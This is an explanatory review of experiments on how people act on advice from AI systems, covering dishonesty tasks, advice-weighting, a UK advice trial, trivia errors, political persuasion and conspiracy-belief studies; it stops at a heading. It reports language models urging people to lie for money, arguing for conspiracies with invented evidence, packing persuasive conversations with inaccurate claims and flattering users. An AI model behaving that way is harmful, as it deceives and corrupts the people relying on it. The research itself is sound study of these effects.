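# How people follow AI advice, including advice to break ethical rules

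## What following advice means and how it is measured

People ask AI systems for advice about money, work, health and quarrels, and many act on the answer. Research on advice-taking studies how much a recommendation changes what the advisee, the person receiving it, thinks or does. Psychologists developed the methods for studying advice from humans. More recent experiments replace the human adviser with a large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, such as those behind chatbots. Some test whether people will lie or excuse a wrong when advised to.

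*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) describes one such experiment, run online. Participants rolled a die in private and typed in the number. Reporting a one was worth £0.50 and each further point added £0.50, up to £3 for a six. The researchers paid these sums to one participant in ten, drawn at random. Before rolling, participants read a short piece of advice, which in some groups came from GPT-J, an open-source language model. One GPT-J text encouraged reporting a higher number than the true one and included the line "No one will know, and you'll get a higher reward."

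Suppose the die shows a two and the participant reports a six, gaining £2 by lying. It is hard to tell whether the participant followed the advice, because some people would have lied without it.

"Following advice" can also mean several things. Participants may act on the advice by reporting a higher number than they rolled. Or the advice may change only their opinion, so that they come to think over-reporting is harmless but still truthfully report a roll of two. They may also rate the advice as clear and helpful without changing their opinion or conduct, so ratings of a chatbot's advice are weak evidence of whether people act on it. Leib and colleagues measured conduct and opinion separately. Participants reported their number, then rated from 0 to 100 how acceptable, common and justifiable it is to report a higher number than the one rolled.

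### Weight on advice

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure the pull of advice directly. The advisee gives a first answer, sees the adviser's answer, and then gives a final one. Psychologists call this arrangement the judge-advisor system. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the usual formula:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

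Someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, an adviser says 600, and the person's final answer is 450. The person has moved 50 km out of a possible 200, so the weight is 50/200 = 0.25. Staying at 400 would give a weight of 0, and adopting 600 would give 1. If the advice matches the first answer, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The measure therefore can't capture the effect of an adviser's agreement, even if it made the person much surer.

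People usually move less than halfway from their first answer towards the advice. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own answer egocentric discounting. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice an average weight of 32 per cent when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37 per cent when it was neutral, and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice. Moving halfway would often be sensible, because the average of two independent, well-meant guesses is usually more accurate than one guess. Giving advice a high weight isn't necessarily a mistake, but it does harm when the advice is worse than the first answer.

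An average weight can also hide how individuals respond. A mean of 0.4 could come from a group in which everyone moves 40 per cent of the way towards the advice, or from one in which four people in ten adopt it fully and the rest ignore it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated these patterns in more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies more people declined the advice than compromised.

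### The die-roll task

Participants who report a die roll don't give an answer before the advice, so there is no first answer to compare their report with. Asking for one would spoil the test, because a participant who had already reported a two could follow the advice only by lying openly. Researchers therefore study the group instead of judging each participant.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, devised the task for students in Zurich. Each student rolled a die unseen and reported the first roll. The experimenters stayed out of the room and invited the students to roll again as often as they liked, so the face left showing on the die did not reveal the first roll.

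A fair die lands on each face one time in six, so honest reports should average (1+2+3+4+5+6)/6 = 3.5, and about 16.7 per cent of them should be sixes. One person who reports a six may have rolled it, but if 40 out of a hundred people report a six, some of them have almost certainly lied.

The excess of sixes yields an estimate of how many people lied all the way to the top. Let s be the share of sixes among the reports, and let p be the share of people with a lower roll who report a six anyway. One sixth of the group rolled a six and report it. The remaining five sixths rolled lower, and a share p of them also report a six. So

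s = 1/6 + (5/6) × p

and solving for p gives

p = (s − 1/6) ÷ (5/6).

When 40 per cent of reports are sixes, p is (0.400 − 0.167)/0.833, or 28 per cent. In the Zurich version, a five paid most and a six paid nothing, so the same formula applies to the share who reported a five. That share was 35 per cent of the 389 first-time participants, which makes p 22 per cent.

The estimate requires a fair die and a group large enough for each number to come up in about one sixth of the rolls. It also assumes that everyone who rolls the top number reports it; if a few report a lower number out of modesty, the estimate is too low. Reading p as the share of the whole group who would lie for the maximum requires a further assumption, that willingness to lie does not depend on the roll. This is doubtful, because someone may be willing to report a four as a five but not a one as a five. The 22 per cent is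 therefore an upper limit on the share of people who would always take the most money.

The formula also misses partial lies. In Zurich, 27 per cent of students reported a four, the second-best number, compared with the 17 per cent expected if everyone were honest. The average report reflects such lies but cannot distinguish many small lies from a few large ones. An average of 4.0 on an ordinary die could mean that one person in five always reports a six, or that six in ten add one point unless they rolled a six. It therefore helps to have both the formula's estimate and the average report.

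People might report low numbers out of modesty about money more than honesty. To check, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 people choose a payment between 0 and 5 francs with no die involved, and 29 of them took the full five. So people held back in the die task because of the die and the rule that came with it. There is also some evidence that the task reflects behavior outside the laboratory. Leib and colleagues cite field studies in which people who lied about a die roll were also more likely to dodge fares on public transport and miss work without a reason.

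### The no-advice baseline

People inflate their rolls even without advice. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 429 experiments of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is the honest average and 1 means everyone claims the top payment, the mean report was 0.234, or an average of about 4.1 on a six-sided die. So if an advised group averages 4.1, some of its members have lied, but the advice may not have caused the lying.

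Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a baseline group, which does the same task without reading any advice. A figure from earlier work is a poor substitute. Country averages in the data of Abeler and colleagues ran as high as about 0.5. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, pooled 565 experiments on dishonesty, and the research-methods blog Data Colada objected that even studies in which people privately flip a coin differ too much to compare or combine meaningfully.

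In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, the 213 people in the baseline reported an average roll of 3.98, and 20.65 per cent of them reported a six. By the formula, about 5 per cent of those who rolled lower than a six claimed one, against about 19 per cent in a group that had read AI advice to lie. The effect of the advice is the difference, about 14 percentage points, because counting the full 19 per cent would include lying that also occurred in the baseline.

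Those baseline figures also show why the choice of measure matters. If all 213 people had reported honestly, there would still be about a 7% chance of that many sixes, so the sixes alone do not establish that anyone in the baseline lied. The average of 3.98, which also reflects partial lies, is high enough to establish that some people did lie.

A study that compares two kinds of advice also needs a baseline group that reads no advice. If people urged to lie report more than people urged to be honest, either text could have caused the gap. Comparing each group with the baseline shows how each text changed what people reported. Weight on advice has a similar but milder problem, because people who answer the same question twice may change their answer on reflection, even without advice.

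### Stated opinions and paid choices

What people say about AI advice can differ a good deal from what they do with it. Leib and colleagues cite a 2018 HSBC survey in which 8 per cent of respondents said they would trust mortgage advice from an AI, about the same share as would trust a horoscope on investments. Yet in Leib and colleagues' own experiment, AI advice to lie influenced people about as much as human advice did. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, draw the same contrast between people's stated reluctance and what they do.

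In an incentivised experiment, participants' choices change how much real money they or others get. A participant who honestly reports rolling a two, for example, gives up the chance of another £2. In a questionnaire about a hypothetical die, respondents can describe themselves as honest, or as unaffected by AI advice, without giving up any money.

Researchers still need self-reports because they can only learn people's opinions by asking, but the timing of the question matters. In the die experiment, participants reported their own roll before rating how justifiable over-reporting is, and people who have just lied have a motive to find lying justifiable. A higher rating in the advised group could therefore reflect a belief that led people to lie or an excuse they made up afterwards.

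Abeler and colleagues found that reports stayed much the same as the most a liar could gain rose from a few cents to 50 dollars, a 500-fold increase. This is reassuring about the size of the sum in a choice over £3, though such a choice may still reveal little about a person's morals for other reasons. Temptations at work can also involve more than 50 dollars, which is beyond the range of their data.

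### What counts as unethical

Köbis and colleagues adopt a common definition of unethical behaviour: acts that harm others and are "either illegal or morally unacceptable to the larger community". Researchers who study advice apply this idea to quite different kinds of conduct. The most studied is lying for money, usually in tasks that use a die or a coin. Researchers also study selfish division, where one person decides how to split a sum and keeps most of it, while the other has no say. Other studies look at whether people judge a wrong acceptable, either their own or someone else's, or refuse to apologise or repair the damage after a quarrel.

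These behaviours do not all fit the definition equally well. In most studies, lying about a die roll takes money only from the research budget. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had the money come from another participant instead, reports shifted down slightly, but in a group of 78 the difference could be due to chance. Dividing money selfishly clearly leaves someone worse off, but it breaks no law, and people disagree about how much one ought to share. Excusing a wrong is a judgement, and it harms someone only if it leads to action. The measures also differ. Experimenters can attach money to a lie or a division, but they mostly learn about excuses and apologies from ratings and stated intentions. Applying a finding that advice increases lying for money to apologies would therefore require separate evidence.

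In all these cases the person performs the act. Köbis and colleagues distinguish the adviser from three other roles in which a machine might corrupt people's behavior: a role model they imitate, a partner that joins in, and a delegate that acts on their behalf. Delegation raises its own problems because someone who only sets a goal for a machine can avoid knowing how the machine reaches it, whereas someone who takes advice has read the recommendation and has to carry it out.

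### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots, most research on machine advice concerned forecasts and estimates, and it produced two findings that seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants decided whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future predictions or to a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make predictions chose it less often, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

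*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite tendency. Across six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. The tasks included making estimates about an image and forecasting how popular songs would become. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

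The two results are compatible, because a person can rely on a machine's estimate at first and stop after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people chose between forecasters after watching the algorithm err, while Logg and colleagues studied how much people relied on advice depending on how it was labeled. Neither group tested whether people would follow a machine's advice to break a rule.

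## How often people act on AI advice, including wrong advice

Surveys and usage data cited in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) suggest that up to 20 per cent of people who use large language models regularly ask them for personal advice. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a trial to learn how often people act on the answers. Two to three weeks later, they asked participants what they had done.

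### The UK trial

In July 2025 the researchers recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK residents online. Participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that topic, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or felt overdue for promotion. They then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then among the most widely used. They knew they were talking to an AI system, and the researchers had told them to treat its advice with caution.

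The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine versions of the conversation. In eight, the chatbot discussed the participant's problem. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the researchers told the chatbot to be especially careful about safety, whether they told it to give specific practical steps, and whether they gave it personal details about the participant. In the ninth, participants talked about a hobby or interest instead.

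About 95 per cent of participants came back for the follow-up. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had talked about a hobby.

### Comparing problems with hobbies

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the 16-point gap comes from the conversations, not from differences between the people. But the chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, about 0.4 per exchange, so the study compares advice about a problem with advice about a hobby rather than with no advice.

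The 75.6 per cent of people who reported following the chatbot's advice may include some who would have done the same without it. For example, someone who sleeps badly may already plan to give up coffee in the evening. If the chatbot recommends this and the person does it, they can truthfully report two weeks later that they followed the advice. To subtract such cases, the researchers would have needed a group with the same problems and no advice, and they would have had to ask both groups whether they had given up evening coffee. The share of people whose behaviour changed because of the advice is probably below 75.6 per cent, but the trial can't show how far below.

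Nobody checked the reports either. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered, or said what they thought would look good. People who said yes may also have made very different amounts of effort, since someone told to exercise more could count a single walk. Members of the hobby group had some of the same reasons to say yes, so the gap between the groups is somewhat more trustworthy than either percentage alone. But people may feel more pressure to claim progress on a serious problem than on a hobby.

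People who discussed health were more likely to report following advice (73.0 per cent) than people who discussed careers (64.8 per cent), with relationships in between. One possible explanation is that people can start going to bed earlier the same night, but changing jobs usually takes more than three weeks.

### Who followed the advice, and when

Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The details included age and other demographic information, questionnaire scores and the participant's answers about the problem. Of the three settings, only this one had a reliable effect, and barely so, as the 95 per cent interval for the increase ran from 0.2 to 8 percentage points. The personalised chatbot did not make more suggestions, so their number does not explain the increase. The researchers think the advice fitted people's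 circumstances better and was easier to carry out.

Luettgau and colleagues also looked at whether people were more careful when more was at stake. An AI grader scored the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. The share of people who said they followed the advice did not differ reliably between low and high stakes, and stayed above 60 per cent when the stakes were higher. They conclude that people do not rely on AI less when the consequences are greater, so developers should build in protections instead of counting on users' discretion.

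The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The estimate suggested that people followed advice less often when the stakes were higher, but its interval was compatible with either a real decline or none. Very little of the advice fell into the highest-stakes category. Participants also chose what to talk about, so those who received high-stakes advice may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, a person who asks about leaving a marriage may be closer to acting than someone who asks about screen time.

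People were most likely to say they had followed AI advice when their problem was moderately severe, and least likely when they rated it very severe, though even then 62 per cent said they had. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users reported following advice more often than others. So did people who found the advice surprising, which is some evidence that they were not just reporting plans they already had.

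Flattery may also make people more likely to follow advice, but this trial is weak evidence for it. The AI grader's overall sycophancy score for the chatbot's messages had no clear relation to whether people followed the advice. When the researchers later split the score into five parts, higher scores on two of them, flattery and seeking the user's approval, were associated with following the advice more often. Splitting a score after the fact can turn up patterns by chance. The researchers also did not control how much the chatbot flattered each user, so the users it complimented may also have been the most eager to act. Experiments that deliberately vary sycophancy are a better test.

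### Five days of relationship advice

Many people use chatbots for more than a single conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) followed 992 people who talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They compared three versions of the model: one given no information about the participant, one given summaries of the earlier conversations, and one given a profile based on a long questionnaire.

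After each session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. Their ratings rose by about 0.08 points per session, or about a third of a point from the first day to the fifth, both with and without personalisation. The rise is small, and the topics might account for part of it, since each day had its own assigned topic.

Personalisation had the opposite effect to the one in the UK trial. On the first day, people with a personalised model were less willing to act on its advice than people with the ordinary model, by 0.34 points in the group with conversation summaries and 0.39 in the group with profiles. By the fifth day, the gap for the profile group had shrunk by about half. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model which seems to know too much too soon may put people off. This can't fully explain the result, because the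 summary group was less willing even on the first day, when there were no earlier conversations to summarise. The researchers also note that both personalised models had different instructions from the ordinary one, which may have changed the advice itself.

The two trials measured different outcomes, which may be why their results disagree. In the UK trial, participants reported weeks later what they had done about a problem they had chosen. Participants in the five-day study said what they would do about a topic the researchers had set. The UK measure is better for predicting behaviour, despite its faults. Neither study provides evidence that a few personal details make an enormous difference, although commercial chatbots can now draw on months of a user's conversations.

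On the last day, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people would accept bad suggestions when money was at stake. They asked participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and promised 10 cents for each physically possible use, plus $2 if every use was valid. Participants could open a panel of AI suggestions, half of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal or slicing loaves of bread. People who had spent the week with a personalised model copied no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. Those whose model had remembered their conversations copied about half a workable suggestion more on average, but this result was exploratory.

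### Well-being and harmful advice

Following the advice did not make people in the UK trial noticeably better off. Straight after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about a hobby, but the difference had gone two to three weeks later. In every version of the conversation, including the one about hobbies, 6 to 8 per cent of participants got worse by a clinically meaningful amount on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety.

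People who said they had followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being than people who said they had not. The same was true of people who had followed advice about their hobbies. Acting on any suggestion may help people, motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to recover, or some participants may tend to answer every question positively. Luettgau and colleagues raise this last possibility, which would also inflate the 75.6 per cent figure.

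Participants saw hardly any harmful advice. A small language model, trained on ratings by doctors, therapists, career coaches and other professionals, screened every message before the participant saw it. If it flagged a message, the chatbot wrote another. When the researchers later reviewed the flagged messages, they judged that 0.09 per cent of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these.

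The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the researchers reviewed only what the filter had caught. In tests, the filter correctly sorted clearly safe from clearly harmful advice 96 per cent of the time, but the professionals who rated the answers often disagreed about how harmful a given answer was. The trial also measured how people responded to mostly sensible advice. Experiments with known right answers are better suited to testing whether people follow bad advice as readily.

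### Film questions that the AI gets wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants all got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could always decline to answer. Only some had access to AI advice.

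The wrong answers were real errors by a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, on questions the researchers chose because it gets them wrong. They asked about minor visual details, reasoning that these would seldom appear in the text such models train on. For example, the model described Monica's car as a small Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo. In the first experiment, participants who wanted advice sent the question to the live model. In the other four, they saw one of three answers the model had given earlier.

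In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The remaining three experiments also measured how many answers were right, and added a version in which participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

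| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer: no AI / AI | Answered correctly: no AI / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: advice on request | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| Third: advice on request | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| Fourth: advice on request, with reminders of the payment | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| Fourth: advice on request, with reminders of the payment | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
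| Fifth: advice shown automatically | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| Fifth: advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, people without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2 per cent, a difference of about 18 questions in every hundred. Some people with AI must therefore have given up answers they would have got right. If they had only guessed where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", that would have added wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones.

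Some of those lost answers were probably guesses. The marking was generous. "Green", "brown" or "blue" counted as correct for the turtle, and "a car" counted for Monica's vehicle. Someone guessing from common sense could score a point that someone who copied a confident, specific and wrong answer would miss. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the questions, but this doesn't undermine the finding that people took the AI's answer over their own.

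Only the third experiment measured confidence. Without payment, people who had no AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, close to the 28 per cent of questions they got right. People with AI rated theirs at 75.9 but got only 10 per cent right. With payment, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and roughly double that, 73.5, with it.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that among participants who asked a generative AI system for advice, those with more confidence in themselves tended to give slightly less complete answers. Among those who declined the advice, confidence had no clear relation to how complete their answers were.

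Participants presumably didn't know that Marcoccia and colleagues had picked questions on which the model fails, so deferring to it could have been a sensible way to save effort. The researchers argue that it couldn't have been, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But chatbots answer most questions about well-known films correctly, and the researchers found that three newer models were often right on five of the six questions, though all of them failed on the one about Monica's car. Someone who has had good answers from chatbots before, and doesn't remember the turtle, has a reason to believe the next answer. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use, but they show how completely people can adopt wrong advice when they know little about the subject themselves.

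### When mistakes cost money

Paying people for accuracy made them somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, where participants got a reminder of the payment at every question, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. They also declined to answer more often and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people can still use their own judgement but are unwilling to.

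Even so, most of the effect of AI remained. With these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50 per cent sure. Paid participants with AI in the fourth experiment got 16 per cent of the questions right and declined 8 per cent, which leaves 76 per cent wrong. Their average result per question was

(0.16 × 10) − (0.76 × 10) = −6 cents.

The paid group without AI answered 27 per cent of the questions correctly, declined 41 per cent and got 32 per cent wrong, losing half a cent on average. If the people with AI had declined every question, they would have lost nothing.

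Ten cents is a small incentive, and larger sums might have more effect. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and paying them did not remove the effect either.

In the fifth experiment, people could not choose whether to ask the AI. Its answer appeared next to every question, much as a search engine shows its summaries. The results hardly changed. These people had not asked for advice, so they can't have followed it because they went to the trouble of asking, as people who do ask might.

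### An adviser that argues for the wrong answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested advice that came with arguments, unlike the film trivia advice, and this time the researchers planted the errors. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for whichever answer they assigned. A notice warned the students that the adviser might not always be correct.

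In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been very unsure about. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right changed the student's answer 95 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for one that had always been wrong. When students did not learn the correct answers, the figures were 90 and 89 per cent, so the adviser's record made almost no difference.

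Those rates are high partly because the students had little confidence in their first answers. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. They therefore ran a harder test with 420 students. Each student's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, on average 95 out of 100. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

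With feedback, 21 per cent of students gave up their correct answer when the adviser had been wrong four times before, and 67 per cent did so when it had been right four times. Without feedback, the shares were 48 and 38 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback protected students from an adviser that was always wrong, but it also made them more willing to believe a wrong answer from one that had been right until then. Most people probably use chatbots that are more like the second adviser, usually right but occasionally badly wrong.

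When students had felt confident about a question, they could partly tell good arguments from bad ones, because they had some knowledge to check them against. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any track record, it changed their minds on these questions 84 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent of the time when it argued for a falsehood. On questions where students were unsure, true and false arguments worked about equally well.

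The students who received feedback could tell that the bad adviser was often wrong, but they thought honest mistakes about as likely a cause as instructions to mislead them. If a shop instructed its chatbot to recommend the product with the highest margin, customers who noticed that the recommendations were poor might assume it was making mistakes. However, Jones and colleagues were not selling anything, and customers may be more suspicious of a shop than students are of a university experiment.

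### When people keep their own answer

Other research is much more reassuring. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined ten datasets in which people made a choice, saw an AI system's choice and could then change their minds. When the AI was wrong and contradicted their first choice, people kept that choice 80 per cent of the time.

Part of this is stubbornness. People in the same datasets were also unlikely to change their minds when the AI contradicted them and was right, and the AI was right 77 per cent of the time overall. Research on human advice has found the same tendency, called egocentric discounting, which protects people from bad advice but also leads them to reject good advice.

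The people who answered the film questions saw the AI's answer before committing to one, and many had no answer of their own. That may explain much of the difference, although no one has tested it on the same questions. The students who talked to GPT-4.5 had already committed to an answer and felt sure of it, yet many changed it. In the harder test, Jones and colleagues also had some students read a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply. Of those students, 17 per cent abandoned their own answer, close to the 20 per cent in the ten datasets. The figure was 42 per cent among students who had a conversation with the adviser.

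## How AI conversations and suggestions change opinions

Unlike the film questions and physics puzzles, which had right answers, many subjects people discuss with AI systems, such as tax or immigration, have no agreed answer. Researchers therefore measure how much people's opinions change. A chatbot can change opinions by arguing for a view, and a writing assistant can do so by suggesting slanted sentences while someone writes about the subject.

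### Arguing about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments with chatbots, which included 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to win them over to one side, and then rated the statement again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

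On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points. If the control group averaged 50, people who had talked to a persuasive model would average about 59. The effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement. It was larger for them partly because someone who already rates a statement at 95 can rise by only five points.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, when developers shape how a trained model answers, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

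Hackenburg and colleagues also tried their own post-training, using a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less than a point on average.

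Giving the models personal information about participants, such as their starting opinion, age or party, made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. All the models could still respond to what people wrote in the conversation, so this result measures only the effect of the extra information.

What the models said mattered more. The researchers compared eight sets of instructions, including ones that told the model to tell stories or appeal to the participant's values. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across all eight, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

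That relationship doesn't prove that the claims persuaded people, because a model that makes more claims may differ in other ways. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested this more directly by making some models write messages of about 50 words at human typing speed. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. People's ratings of argument strength and how much they had learned dropped most, while their ratings of how understood they felt dropped about half as much. The slower models also had less room to explain each claim, so the number of claims may not account for the whole drop in persuasion.

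When the AI made more claims, it often made more errors. In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker that the researchers had tested against professional human fact-checkers judged 81 per cent of claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. Those conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average version.

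The errors were probably a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

One month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect on their opinions remained. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people to rate their opinions again five to ten months after the conversation, and the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would have to keep having these conversations with people to maintain its gains. These participants were paid, and people may be less willing to spend nine minutes discussing pensions with a chatbot in their own time.

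### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have long regarded conspiracy beliefs as resistant to evidence, and earlier corrections usually had modest effects. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a conversation with an AI system reduced these beliefs substantially. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why, and the model responded to their reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other.

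*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment, changing one feature at a time to find out why it works. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 points |
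| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 points |
| AI has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the version without facts or reasoning was reliably weaker than the standard one. The AI in that version still said that the theory was false, but it relied more on stories and on the harm that such beliefs do to others. Tone and framing may still have some effect, because the experiment could detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, which is more than half the standard effect.

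The short replies contained a third fewer claims than the standard ones but worked at least as well. In the political results, by contrast, more claims meant more persuasion. One possible reason for the difference is that participants had already explained why they believed the theory, so a few relevant facts could answer them.

This may also explain a second disagreement. In the political experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, but Costello and colleagues found that a single message replying to the participant's own reasons kept about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation.

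Their second experiment included a control group that talked to the AI about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 among people who had the standard conversation. Even so, most people didn't abandon their theory. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23 per cent ended below it.

People don't seem to change their opinions mainly because they defer to machines. Those with little trust in AI still moved about 11 points more than the control group. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that talking with an AI reduces these beliefs even when people think it is a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots change beliefs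 about health despite, not because of, being seen as AI.

### True and misleading arguments

These results could be good news if they mean that people change their minds when they meet relevant evidence. But the AI in the conspiracy experiments argued almost entirely for the truth. Researchers need to have the same AI argue for falsehoods as well to find out whether people respond to good arguments or to anything that looks like one.

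Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o had almost as large an effect in both directions. One participant thought it 49 per cent likely that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and 99 per cent likely after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence.

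Misled participants then had a second conversation, in which they learned about the deception and saw the false claims rebutted. Belief fell to 10 for the participant with the chemtrail theory, and average belief in the first experiment ended about six points below where it had started. This is reassuring about the harm, but it doesn't show whether people weighed the correction on its merits or moved towards whatever they had read last.

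When claims from the 2026 political experiments were fact-checked, accurate and inaccurate ones turned out to be about equally persuasive. The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People do seem to respond sensibly to evidence, as the optimistic reading holds, but they can't tell during a conversation whether the evidence is real.

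The AI was somewhat more persuasive when it argued for the truth. When it argued against a conspiracy theory, 16 per cent of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points when promoting a theory, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against one. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead.

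In the remaining conversations, the AI was still about 64 per cent as effective at misleading people as usual, although it made few false claims. It could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Checking each claim separately would miss this, so a good test also has to check whether the conclusion is right. That is possible for chemtrails but much harder for tax policy, so the political experiments can't show whether people's opinions got better or worse.

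### Suggestions while writing

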